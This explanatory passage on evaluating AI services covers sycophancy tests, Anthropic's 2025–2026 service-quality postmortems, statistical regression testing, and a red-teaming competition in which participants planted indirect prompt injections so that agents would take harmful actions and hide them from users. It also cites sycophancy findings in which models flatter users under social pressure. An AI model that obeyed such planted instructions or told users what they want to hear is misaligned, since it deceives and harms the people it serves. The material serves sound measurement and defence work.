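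A short test can miss this kind of failure. *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear* (2026) scored advice on dementia care out of 7 while raising the social pressure in the prompt over five levels. Mistral Large's average fell from 5.4 at the fourth level to 0.2 at the fifth, and GPT-5's fell from 6.4 to 4.0. Older tests may also no longer detect sycophancy in newer models. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), established sycophancy questions gave rates at or near zero for three recent models. One of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, still showed plenty of social sycophancy, or undue validation of the user, though the test for this used only ten prompts.

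A newer version can also be worse than the one it replaces. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compared three generations of Google's Gemini models on a scale where a higher score means more sycophancy. The average rose from 1.43 for Gemini 2.0 to 1.83 for Gemini 2.5, then fell to 1.48 for Gemini 3.0. The rise was modest overall but concentrated in certain kinds of question and certain models, so it could easily go unnoticed in an average score.

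## Faults in Claude's service that evaluations missed in 2025 and 2026

The GPT-4o update changed the model itself. A service can also get worse while its model stays the same, because the answers depend on the servers, settings and instructions around the model. This happened to Anthropic's Claude in August and September 2025 and again in March and April 2026. Each time, users complained for weeks before the company found three unrelated causes that overlapped in time.

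### August and September 2025

According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the first cause was a routing error. From 5 August, Anthropic's software mistakenly sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for an upcoming version of the model that could take in a million tokens at once. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests over the available servers, sent many more requests to the wrong servers. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

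The fault affected some users more than others because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the previous message. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server, and some had many. On Amazon's cloud service, the share of messages misrouted never exceeded 0.18%. Two customers could therefore accurately report opposite experiences of the same model in the same week.

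The second fault began on 25 August with a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The software occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some people who asked a question in English got a Thai greeting mid-answer, and others got code with obvious syntax errors. Willison quotes a status notice in which Anthropic reported 56.5 hours of degraded answers from Claude Opus 4.1 and said it had reversed the rollout responsible. The notice's dates match the postmortem's dates for corrupted output from that model. Sonnet 4 had the same problem until 2 September.

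The compiler fault's history went back further, to December 2024, when Anthropic's engineers noticed that the system sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero on TPUs. The model calculated probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, had moved some steps to 32 bits for speed. Two parts of the program could then identify different tokens as the most probable. The engineers added a workaround, then removed it in late August 2025 when they corrected the mismatch.

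The workaround had also hidden a second fault, in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. The method was supposed to be inexact only about very unlikely tokens, but with certain batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results. Failures also depended on which operations ran before and after it and on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Opus 3. It could not reproduce the fault in Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there too.

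Before a release, Anthropic runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers try the model, and gives the change to a small group of users first. Anthropic says these checks missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a task with a corrupted step can still count as a success. The evaluations were also noisy, so a small decline looked like chance. They did not run continuously on the live servers, and an evaluation sent to a correctly configured server cannot reveal a routing error. Complaints spiked on 29 August, but staff did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change, which had seemed routine.

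### How a rare fault disappears in an average

Suppose normal answers succeed 80% of the time and answers from a misconfigured server succeed 50% of the time. (Anthropic did not publish the real rates.) If the faulty server handles a share f of requests, the average success rate falls by only 30 × f points. The sample-size formula used earlier for benchmark scores then gives the number of independent answers a tester needs from each version, with 5% significance and 80% power:

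n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ (0.3 × f)²

| Share of requests affected | Average success rate | Answers needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 79.76% | about 435,000 |
| 5% | 78.5% | about 11,000 |
| 16% | 75.2% | about 1,100 |
| 100% | 50% | a few dozen |

Because f is squared, a fault that is 20 times rarer takes 400 times as many answers to detect. A fault that is obvious when its server is tested alone is therefore practically undetectable in measurements of the whole service. Sticky routing makes detection even harder, because requests in one conversation tend to reach the same server and so provide less evidence than requests from separate conversations. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) studies this dilution experimentally, comparing how well several tests detect a compressed version of a model as it supplies a growing share of the responses.

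Users collectively send far more requests than any evaluation includes, and each user cares about the bad answers they get rather than the average. If every message had an independent 0.8% chance of going wrong, someone who sent 45 messages would have about a 30% chance of getting at least one bad answer.

A specific symptom is much easier to detect than a lower average. If a working server never puts Thai characters into an English answer, one case proves a fault. If a fault does this in 0.8% of answers, testing about 200 answers gives an 80% chance of seeing it at least once, while detecting the fault from the average success rate would take 435,000 answers. After the incident Anthropic added a check for unexpected characters to its release process, but this kind of check only works for symptoms that somebody has thought of in advance.

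### March and April 2026

The second set of faults was in the software around the model, which manages the conversation, tools and standing instructions. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products. Developers who called the models directly were not affected.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long reasoning sometimes made the program look frozen. Users soon complained that it seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people left it at medium, and on 7 April the company reversed the change, calling it "the wrong tradeoff". Its internal evaluations had shown slightly lower intelligence in exchange for much shorter waits, but the company misjudged how much the loss would matter to users. InfoQ's *Anthropic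 Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) is therefore not quite right to count this among the problems that the evaluations failed to catch.

The caching bug followed on 26 March. Claude Code normally sends the earlier conversation, including the model's reasoning, with each new request. The servers cache a processed copy so that the next request needs less processing, but they delete it after a period of inactivity. Anthropic therefore decided that Claude Code would drop the old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour, so that the servers had less to reprocess.

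Instead, it dropped the old reasoning on every later turn of that session and kept only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning behind the current step disappeared. Claude carried on without a record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and pick odd tools. Each deletion also made the cached copy useless, which Anthropic thinks is why users separately complained that their usage limits were running out too quickly.

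The change had passed human and automated code review, unit tests (which check small parts of a program), end-to-end tests (which check the whole) and use by Anthropic's staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One of them suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tried the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

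Anthropic describes idle sessions as a corner case. Willison (2026) had 11 of them open when he read the postmortem, and he estimates that he spends more time prompting in such sessions than in new ones. The testers' idea of normal use evidently differed from that of at least some customers.

The third change, on 16 April, was an instruction that limited Claude to 25 words between tool uses and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

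If the score dropped from 80% to 77%, detecting the change with independent samples would take about 2,800 answers per version. When a company runs many evaluations, one score may also drop by chance. The same drop in two models makes chance a less likely explanation, though the two results are not independent, because the models are related and answered the same questions. Withdrawing one sentence has little downside, so the company did not need strong proof before acting.

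Anthropic credits users who sent feedback from inside the program or posted examples that others could reproduce. In one exchange on Hacker News, a discussion site, a user identified five conversations for Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who posted as bcherny. The user's sessions were already running at high effort, which ruled out the lower default effort setting as the cause. Cherny read the conversations and found that Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented details, such as a version number, a lead he could not have gotten from a success rate.

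InfoQ describes an audit by one user, Stella Laurenzo, of 6,852 Claude Code sessions containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had become quicker to edit files and less likely to do research first. These symptoms fit the causes Anthropic identified, although its postmortem does not confirm everything in her audit.

### Mostly ordinary faults

Four of the six causes were ordinary software faults: a routing error, a wrong setting, a compiler problem and a mistake in the caching code. A deterministic check close to each fault could have exposed it. A program can compare a request's length with the type of server that received it, or compare the results of the fast search for probable tokens with those of an exact search. For the caching bug, a test could open a session, advance the clock by an hour, send two messages and count the blocks of reasoning in the second request. It could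 compare that count with a stored answer without running the model.

The other two causes were product decisions. An engineer could not tell how the instruction to be brief would affect coding just by reading it, so someone had to measure the effect.

These faults were hard to recognise because they produced plausible but somewhat worse answers in a service where everyone expected some bad ones. In the tax calculator, a routing or caching fault might have caused a crash or the same wrong total each time. The incidents support the view of the CISA officials Spring and Bawa that AI systems need ordinary software testing, and they show that a team can't rely on the final answers to reveal an ordinary bug.

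### A continuous evaluation pipeline

After both incidents, Anthropic promised to test more often and in more places. Its measures, combined with methods from recent research, suggest a testing pipeline that runs from the first edit to the live service.

The pipeline starts with tests that run automatically whenever somebody changes anything that could affect the answers, including a setting or one line of the system prompt. Deterministic tests run first because they use few resources and give a definite result. Evaluations then compare the new version with the old. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and it removes lines one at a time to see what each does.

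Running many comparisons produces false alarms. If a team runs 50 independent comparisons at 5% significance and nothing has changed, there is a 92% chance that at least one will show a decline. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for regression tests on agents, uses the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which ranks the comparisons by strength of evidence and tests the strongest at 0.1% (5% ÷ 50), the next at 5% ÷ 49, and so on. Testing at 0.1% instead of 5% more than doubles the number of runs needed to detect a given decline in one comparison.

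A version that passes goes to a small share of users in a canary release, which limits the damage from a bad change. The release also reduces dilution if everyone in the group gets the new version and the team compares them with similar users on the old one. But a fault that affects 0.8% of requests is just as rare within the group.

Splitting the results by situation helps a team detect faults with fewer sessions. Suppose one session in ten sits idle for an hour, and a bug lowers success in those sessions from 80% to 50%. To detect the drop, the team would need about 2,800 sessions per version if it compared all sessions, but only about 40 per version if it compared just the idle ones. It could expect to find those 40 among 400 sessions. However, the team has to guess which situations matter, and each extra split adds another chance of a false alarm.

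Once a change is live, automatic probes can send the same requests to the service repeatedly. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats detecting the change as a statistical test that has to balance false alarms, missed changes and the cost of the requests. DailyBench, a monitoring project, ran a set of benchmarks on five models four times a day, but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

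Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a much cheaper probe. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the probabilities the model gave to its leading candidates for that token. The probabilities fluctuate from request to request, so the method compares averages:

difference = the average, over all the candidate tokens, of |average log probability before − average log probability after|

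The basic test checks whether a difference is real by shuffling the "before" and "after" measurements many times and counting how often chance alone produces a difference as large as the one observed. In laboratory tests, this method could detect a single step of further training. Hourly probes would cost 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for a test built on 100 algebra questions.

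The researchers followed 189 model versions at ten providers, not including Anthropic, for more than four months. Every hour, they compared one run of 24 probes with the next, making about 375,000 comparisons in total. Testing each comparison at 5% significance would produce nearly 19,000 false alarms even if no model had changed. They therefore reported a change only when the difference was large in itself and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This left 37 suspected changes. None of the providers they contacted confirmed a change. Two did not reply, and two declined to give details.

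A probe like this would have helped little with Anthropic's faults. At a misrouting rate of 0.8%, a set of 24 probes would contain a misrouted request only about one time in six. The caching bug was not in the service that the probes measure. The method also needs token probabilities, which Chauvin and colleagues could get from only 23% of the services they reached through OpenRouter. It does not show whether a change is an improvement or a decline. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) found little association between the results of its audits of model services and accuracy on science questions, but for services with extreme drift, pass rates on Terminal-Bench, a set of multi-step computer tasks, fell as exposure to the tasks grew. An alarm from a probe is best treated as a reason to run a fuller evaluation.

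User reports can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for, but they are slow and hard to interpret. They don't come from a random sample of users, and a rise in reports may reflect news coverage or more customers. Keeping a record of every change and who received it helps staff compare the timing of complaints and releases. Automated workflows are a weak point because nobody watches each answer. One user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that a decline in quality there can go unnoticed until several tasks later.

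Anthropic's privacy rules restrict when engineers may read users' conversations, particularly those not submitted as feedback. The rules protect users, but in 2025 they kept engineers from examining the exchanges needed to reproduce the bugs. The company has promised tools for investigating bug reports while protecting privacy. Engineers can track some signals without reading conversations, such as the number of unexpected characters or the share of requests that miss the cache, but someone must still decide what data these automatic checks process and keep.

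For changes that could make the model less capable, Anthropic has also promised gradual rollouts with "soak periods", in which a change stays at one stage for a set time before more people receive it. The right length depends on the fault. A soak period of a day or two would have included many idle sessions, but the routing error affected few requests for 24 days, until another change made it worse. A soak period tests a change only under the conditions at the time, so later changes to the surrounding system need their own tests.

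If the evidence shows a problem, the team restores the previous version. Rollbacks work best when changes are released separately. The higher effort setting was restored on 7 April, but the caching bug remained for three more days, so a customer who still complained on 8 April could have been describing a different fault. A team should also check that the rollback took effect. InfoQ relays one user's report that the brevity instructions were still in the system prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal.

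Test results can go out of date even without an update. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices and points out that an agent with a memory changes as it accumulates information. It proposes giving evidence defined expiry conditions and making a named owner responsible for the remaining uncertainty. Approval would become "a continuing act" instead of a single decision before deployment.

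### Stopping when the evidence is sufficient

Checking results early and stopping once they seem clear raises the false-alarm rate of an ordinary 5% test, to about 19% with ten evenly spaced looks at the data. Testers may be tempted to do this because repeated evaluation is expensive. Sequential testing lets them check after every run and still control the error rates, because the stopping rules are set in advance.

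Bhardwaj uses a method that Abraham Wald devised in the 1940s, the sequential probability ratio test. Suppose a team wants to know whether an agent still succeeds in 90% of runs or has fallen to 80%. It accepts a 5% risk of failing a sound agent and a 10% risk of passing one that has declined. A running score starts at zero and changes after each run:

after a success, add ln(0.8 ÷ 0.9) = −0.118

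after a failure, add ln(0.2 ÷ 0.1) = +0.693

pass if the score reaches ln(0.10 ÷ 0.95) = −2.25

fail if the score reaches ln(0.90 ÷ 0.05) = +2.89

Each amount measures how much better one hypothesis explains the result than the other. A failure counts for more than a success because a failure is twice as likely at a success rate of 80% as at 90%, while a success is only slightly less likely. The test ends with a pass after twenty successes in a row, or with a fail after five failures in a row. Each failure along the way takes about six more successes to offset.

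A fixed test of the same question would take roughly 100 runs. Bhardwaj says the sequential test averages 52 runs for a sound agent and 34 for one that has declined, but his formula gives about 54 in both cases, nearly 50% fewer than the fixed test. If the true success rate is around 85%, midway between the two hypotheses, the average rises to about 80 runs, and some tests take much longer.

In Bhardwaj's experiments on small tasks in online shopping, customer support and programming, the sequential test stopped after 22 runs instead of 100 and cut costs by 78%. This was the method's best case, because every run passed and the test always stopped at the earliest possible point. Bhardwaj had not yet planted any regressions for the test to find.

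Bhardwaj's other main result is hard to interpret for the same reason. AgentAssay also reduces each run to a "fingerprint" of 14 numbers that describe, for example, which tools the agent used, how many steps it took and what the run cost. A statistical test then compares the average fingerprints of two sets of runs. Bhardwaj reports that the test detected behavioural changes 86% of the time, while pass-or-fail testing detected none. But the pass rate hadn't declined, so pass-or-fail testing had nothing to detect, and because no faults were planted, nobody can say how many of the fingerprint alarms mattered. The idea is still promising for faults like the caching bug, which might change the number of steps and the cost without affecting the final result.

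The full version of AgentAssay also analyses recorded runs, and Bhardwaj reports a cost saving of 100% because it made no new runs. This can work for checking rules against past behaviour. But as he acknowledges, it cannot test a new version that has no recordings yet, which a team needs to do before a release.

His tasks cost less than a cent per run. He estimates that complex agents cost $5 to $15 per run, so running each of 50 scenarios 100 times would cost $25,000 to $75,000 per regression check. He recommends a limit of 30 runs per scenario in routine testing and aims only to detect declines of at least 15 points. Even then, the sequential test needs 26 to 28 runs on average, so many tests would reach the limit without a conclusive result.

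AgentAssay therefore allows a third verdict, "inconclusive", alongside pass and fail. If a team requires a success rate of at least 85%, 45 successes in 50 runs are not enough to pass, because the lower end of the 95% interval is about 79%. If the success rate stays at 90%, the lower end rises to 83% after 100 runs and exceeds 85% only after about 200. AgentAssay releases a version that passes, provided the tests cover enough of the agent's behaviour, and blocks one that fails. It refers an inconclusive result to a person, who decides whether to pay for more runs or accept the risk.

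## A red-teaming competition: searching for failures instead of measuring an average

A regression test covers only the requests its writers thought of, however many times it runs them. In red teaming, people or programs search for requests the writers missed. They try to make the system fail, study each reply and try again.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red teaming" to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. American planners used red for the Soviet Union in Cold War simulations. In the 1980s, the US National Security Agency set up red teams to test classified computer systems by acting as attackers. AI developers later adopted the practice, and in 2023 the hacker conference DEF CON held the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time.

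A benchmark gives every system the same questions, whereas a red team can adapt its inputs to the system it is testing and look for the worst behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) emphasises this advantage. Suppose the shop wants to know whether its refund agent will ever pay out more than the rules allow. In 500 typical refund requests, perhaps nobody asks for too much, so the agent could score 100% without being tested on this. A red teamer would ask for too much in many different ways and concentrate on whichever came closest to working.

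### The competition

Gray Swan, an AI security company in Pittsburgh, hosted a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Anthropic proposed the competition, and the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers sponsored it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, helped design the analysis.

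An indirect prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker places in material an agent will read, such as an email or web page, to make the agent act against its user's wishes. In a blog post, *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, CAISI says it wants competitions as well as fixed tests because real attackers keep inventing new methods and adapting them to their targets, so a stored set of attacks goes out of date.

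The organisers wrote 41 scenarios. In 18, the agent used tools for work such as online shopping or healthcare, in 15 it wrote code, and in eight it operated a computer through the screen. Each scenario fixed the user's task, the one place where the participant could insert text, and the harmful action the participant had to get the agent to take. In most scenarios, the agent's final reply also had to give the user no sign that anything had gone wrong.

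The test oracle had two checks. A program compared the agent's actions with the target action, and a model judge scored the reply from 0 to 10 on each criterion, with a pass mark of 7. Most scenarios used both, but seven used only the program and two used only the model judge.

Participants saw the models under random names, so they could not pick targets by reputation. They could try an attack as often as they liked and submit it for judging when they thought it had worked. The totals below exclude exact duplicates.

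| | Number |
|---|---|
| Participants | 464 |
| Models | 13 |
| Attempts | 271,588 |
| Attempts submitted for judging | 67,634 |
| Successful attacks | 8,648 |

Every model failed at least once. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst, failing in 8.5% of attempts and at least once in each of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, failing in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts and in 13 of the 37 scenarios. The two smaller Claude models failed in 1.0% and 1.3% of attempts. Across all 13 models, capability did not predict resistance well. Kimi K2 scores about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, but it failed in 4.8% of attempts, compared with Gemini's 8.5%. Developers have since replaced these models, so the figures are more useful for understanding the method than for choosing a product.

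The random names and automatic checks make favouritism unlikely, even though Anthropic proposed the competition and its models did best. Most models also faced a similar number of attackers, between 130 and 160. Claude models had already been the most resistant in a larger challenge that Gray Swan held in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes that event, in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Experts from the UK and US government institutes were available to settle appeals against the automatic judge.

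### What an attack success rate measures

The attack success rate for the whole competition is 3.2% when successful attacks are divided by all attempts, and 12.8% when they are divided by only the attacks that participants submitted for judging. Both figures are correct, so a reader who sees only "attack success rate" can't tell which denominator was used.

Neither figure estimates how often ordinary users encounter a failure. Most emails contain no hostile instructions, and an agent can fail in this way only if it reads some. Finding out what ordinary users experience requires a different kind of test, which NIST compared with red-teaming in a pilot.

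The rate does not measure how often real attacks succeed either. Participants could see the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action to aim for, whereas a real attacker would have to guess much of this. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are in a single turn. The conditions did favor the attackers, but the rate also includes failed attempts by beginners and early drafts by experts, so a skilled attacker with a finished attack could succeed more often than the average.

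The results for Claude Opus 4.5 depend heavily on the attacks used. The first two rows below come from the competition and its follow-up. The others come from a separate Gray Swan benchmark, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success rate |
|---|---|
| All attempts in the competition | 0.5% |
| 2,679 attacks that had already worked on at least one model | 2.5% |
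| "Very strong" attacks, one attempt | 4.7% |
| The same, ten attempts | 33.6% |
| The same, 100 attempts | 63% |

Even the ranking of the models can change. When the organisers reran the 2,679 attacks on every model, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 45% of the time and was no longer the weakest, because two other models failed more than half the time. A company can also report very different rates for one product. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks that OpenAI's automated red-teaming model typed into the chat, but on 3.77% of attacks hidden in outside content.

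The competition's confidence intervals look too narrow. The success rate for agents with tools was 4.82%, plus or minus 0.14 percentage points, which is about what the ordinary formula for independent attempts gives. But the average participant made 585 attempts, and a few skilled people accounted for a disproportionate share of the results. Attempts by the same person are clustered, not independent, so the correct interval would be wider.

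*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published comparisons of attack success rates are unsound. In one, a new attack method scored 89% and an older one 31%. The new method succeeded on a goal if any of 392 responses did, while the older one had a single response per goal. If each response has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 succeeds 98% of the time, so the comparison could not show which method was better.

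Errors by the judge can also create a difference between equally safe systems. The rate that a tester should expect to measure is:

measured rate = (share of real successes the judge recognises) × (true rate) + (share of failures the judge wrongly counts as successes) × (1 − true rate)

Suppose two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%. On the first, the judge correctly identifies 76% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 16% of failed ones as successes. On the second, those figures are 90% and 30%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. For a very resistant model, false alarms matter most. If the true rate is 0.5% and the judge wrongly counts 1% of failed attacks as successes, the measured rate is about three times the true rate. The competition reduces this risk by using a program to check the agent's actions.

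### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

An attacker usually needs only one success and can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If an attack succeeds on average once in 1,000 tries, the chance that 1,000 tries all fail is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%.

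| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% |

An attacker needs only one of k attempts to succeed, which is what pass@k measures, while the shop needs its agent to hold out in all k, which is pass^k. A refund agent that behaves correctly in 99.9% of runs would look excellent on a benchmark, but somebody with a script could make 1,000 attempts in an afternoon and, at that rate, would get about one failure on average. Limiting how many requests one customer can send may therefore protect the shop more than a small improvement in the model.

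Real attempts are not independent, and the formula can mislead if p is only an average. Opus 4.5's 4.7% failure rate for one attempt would imply 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100, but the benchmark found 33.6% and 63%. This is probably because some targets were much harder than others, so further attempts on them achieved little. The competition results are consistent with this explanation, as there were 24 scenarios out of 37 in which nobody made Opus 4.5 fail.

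The average success rate can also stay the same while the risk from repeated attempts grows. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests under 49 different settings of two old Llama 2 models. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature, because requests that had almost never succeeded now had a small chance of succeeding. To assess the risk from persistent attackers, a tester therefore has to measure repeated attempts directly.

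### Why a repair is hard to confirm

The team only had to rerun its four test cases to check the correction to the tax calculator's rounding. Suppose a red teamer finds a message that makes the refund agent pay $200 when the limit is $100. The shop rewrites the agent's instructions, sends the message again, and gets a refusal.

That refusal is weak evidence that the repair worked. If the message had worked in half of all runs, a useless repair would pass a single retest half the time. Five retests would reduce that chance to 3%. This matters in practice because Dziemian and colleagues found that successful attacks did not always work again on the same model. They had tested each attack only once because repeating more than 250,000 attempts was impractical.

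Even 50 refusals would show only that the shop had dealt with one message. Another customer might word the request differently, so the shop has to test a range of similar messages. It could write 600 variants, changing the wording, language, amount and type of customer, and use half of them to develop the repair. If 60 of the other 300 worked before the repair and none works afterwards, the rule of three puts the remaining failure rate for similar messages below about 1%. That is a large improvement, but an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts at a 1% success rate would almost certainly succeed at least once.

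It is hard to tell how much of a family of attacks a given set covers. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment in which two automated tools attacked the same small model on 560 tasks. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies with three new attacks on 40 tasks chosen as known weak spots. Under the attack that worked best against it, the copy trained on the larger collection failed on 19 tasks, and the other copy failed on 11.

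The margin of error on that 20-point difference is about 21 points if the two results are independent, so this comparison alone proves little. But the larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups. The researchers plausibly suggest that once a tool finds an attack that works, it tends to reuse it in different words, so thousands of successes may represent only a few weaknesses. Human attackers can do this too. In the Gray Swan competition, one group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

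A repair can also make a system less useful. *ARES* (2026) describes a framework that finds and repairs weaknesses automatically. Its discovery rate fell from 63.5% on the original model to 4.3% after the repair. The remaining failures were mostly ambiguous cases, and trying to remove them tends to make a model refuse harmless requests. The same framework searched both times, so the second search may have missed the same weaknesses as the first. A shop should test its repair with different attackers and with ordinary requests. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports both rates for a new model, which refused 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones.

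Sometimes the team can fix a failure outside the model. If the shop's payment program rejects every refund above $100, no wording can get past the limit, and a few ordinary test cases are enough to check it. Dziemian and colleagues recommend defences of this kind, which limit what an agent can do. Such defences work only where someone can state the rule exactly. For other failures, the team has to sample the family again after each change to the model or its instructions, because a later update can undo a fix.

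### A standing programme

A company that releases a new model every few months needs to repeat this work. The first step is to decide which harms to look for, which version to test, and whether to include the filters and limits that protect the finished product.

Different testers suit different parts of the job. Experts can recognise a dangerous answer in their own field, crowds bring variety, and programs can make far more attempts than people. Reflection AI's report lists nearly all of these for one model, including a specialist security firm, outside and internal red teams, an automated attacker and a public competition. Developers also pay individuals for findings. In *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, Anthropic announced rewards of up to $25,000 for a verified method of getting past an unreleased safety system across many topics.

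Gray Swan's chief executive says in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) that fewer people are now capable of testing these systems and willing to do it. The best performer in the company's early contests was a lawyer from Melbourne, but attacking an agent now takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. The competition that opened in October 2026 offered $300,000 in prizes, more than seven times the prize money of the one described here, and included exercises for beginners.

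Findings need a severity grade because a simple count gives a rude reply the same weight as a stolen password. Anthropic proposed a scale for attacks that get an AI system to help with hacking, after finding no agreed way to describe their severity. The scale runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4, according to IT Brief New Zealand, and is based on factors including how much capability an attacker gains and how broad that gain is. A later safety report could then include the limited but useful statement that Anthropic had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Claude Fable 5.1.

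A report on the programme should include more than a success rate. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses six measures:

- confirmed new weaknesses per unit of time
- the number of threat categories covered
- the spread of severity
- false alarms, checked by experts
- the share of failures that testers can reproduce
- how much the findings differ from known attacks

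At each release, the company then needs to rerun old attacks to check that its repairs have lasted, and try new ones to find weaknesses nobody has repaired. OpenAI says that for GPT-6 Astra it used regression tests to check that jailbreaks from earlier rounds no longer worked, and ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers.

### Criticisms and replies

Majumdar and colleagues complain that AI red teams concentrate on flaws in a finished model and neglect the people, software and organisation around it. They want red teams involved from the first proposal until the system is retired, starting early enough to ask whether the product needs AI at all. The Gray Swan competition is open to this criticism because the organisers asked developers to switch off their filters and gave each attack a single turn. Switching off the filters was reasonable for comparing models, since a good filter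 could hide a weak model. But a company can't infer its product's risk from the result, because the risk may be lower with filters in place or higher if an attacker can continue over several turns.

Methods also differ widely. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) found that some organisations ran one round and others several, that crowdsourced testers worked under time limits, and that there was no standard for what to disclose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that results depend on who the testers are, what instructions they receive, how many rounds they run and which tools the model can use. Reporting was still uneven when VentureBeat compared three developers, only one of which published how attackers' success grew with repeated attempts. People also disagree about what counts as a success. When a hacker claimed to have broken Claude Fable 5's safeguards soon after its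 launch in June 2026, Anthropic replied that the result was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

Chouldechova and colleagues partly defend red teaming by describing much of it as an "existence proof", which shows that a failure can happen but doesn't estimate how often. One reproducible failure is enough for that, whoever found it and however many attempts it took. Uneven methods matter much more when a company uses the results to claim that its new model is safer than the old one, because the attackers, the number of attempts and the judge's error rates then have to be comparable for both models.

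The lack of an agreed stopping point is harder to answer. In the competition, successes rose roughly in line with attempts and showed no sign of running out after three weeks. A team could stop when it finds only rewordings of known attacks, but it might miss other weaknesses, as the automated tools in Zorz's article did when they stopped covering new ground early. It is safer to fix the budget beforehand and publish it with the results, so that readers know how hard the team looked. Ordinary security testing has no natural end either, which supports the CISA officials' view that AI red teaming belongs within software testing.

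## NIST's pilot: fixed prompts, red teaming and ordinary users compared

Gray Swan's competition showed how agents fail under attack, but not how often ordinary users encounter failures. In a pilot called ARIA 0.1, the US standards institute NIST tested the same applications with a short list of fixed prompts, deliberate attacks (red teaming) and ordinary users. Five organisations submitted seven applications for three tasks, according to *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025). The applications had to discuss a TV series without giving away later episodes (TV Spoilers), suggest food that fitted a person's diet (Meal Planner) or plan a trip (Pathfinder).

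NIST tested every application in three ways:

- For fixed prompts, which NIST calls model testing, an engineer ran a script of three messages about television, eight about meals or five about travel.
- In red teaming, people tried to make the application break the rules of its task.
- In field testing, ordinary users chatted until they felt they had the information they needed, then filled in a questionnaire.

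All eight meal prompts were about hamburgers and hot dogs. Most were for the Fourth of July and added a new condition, such as a vegetarian guest, a $50 budget or a nut allergy. Field testers could plan any meal they liked.

### Harmless tasks in place of serious risks

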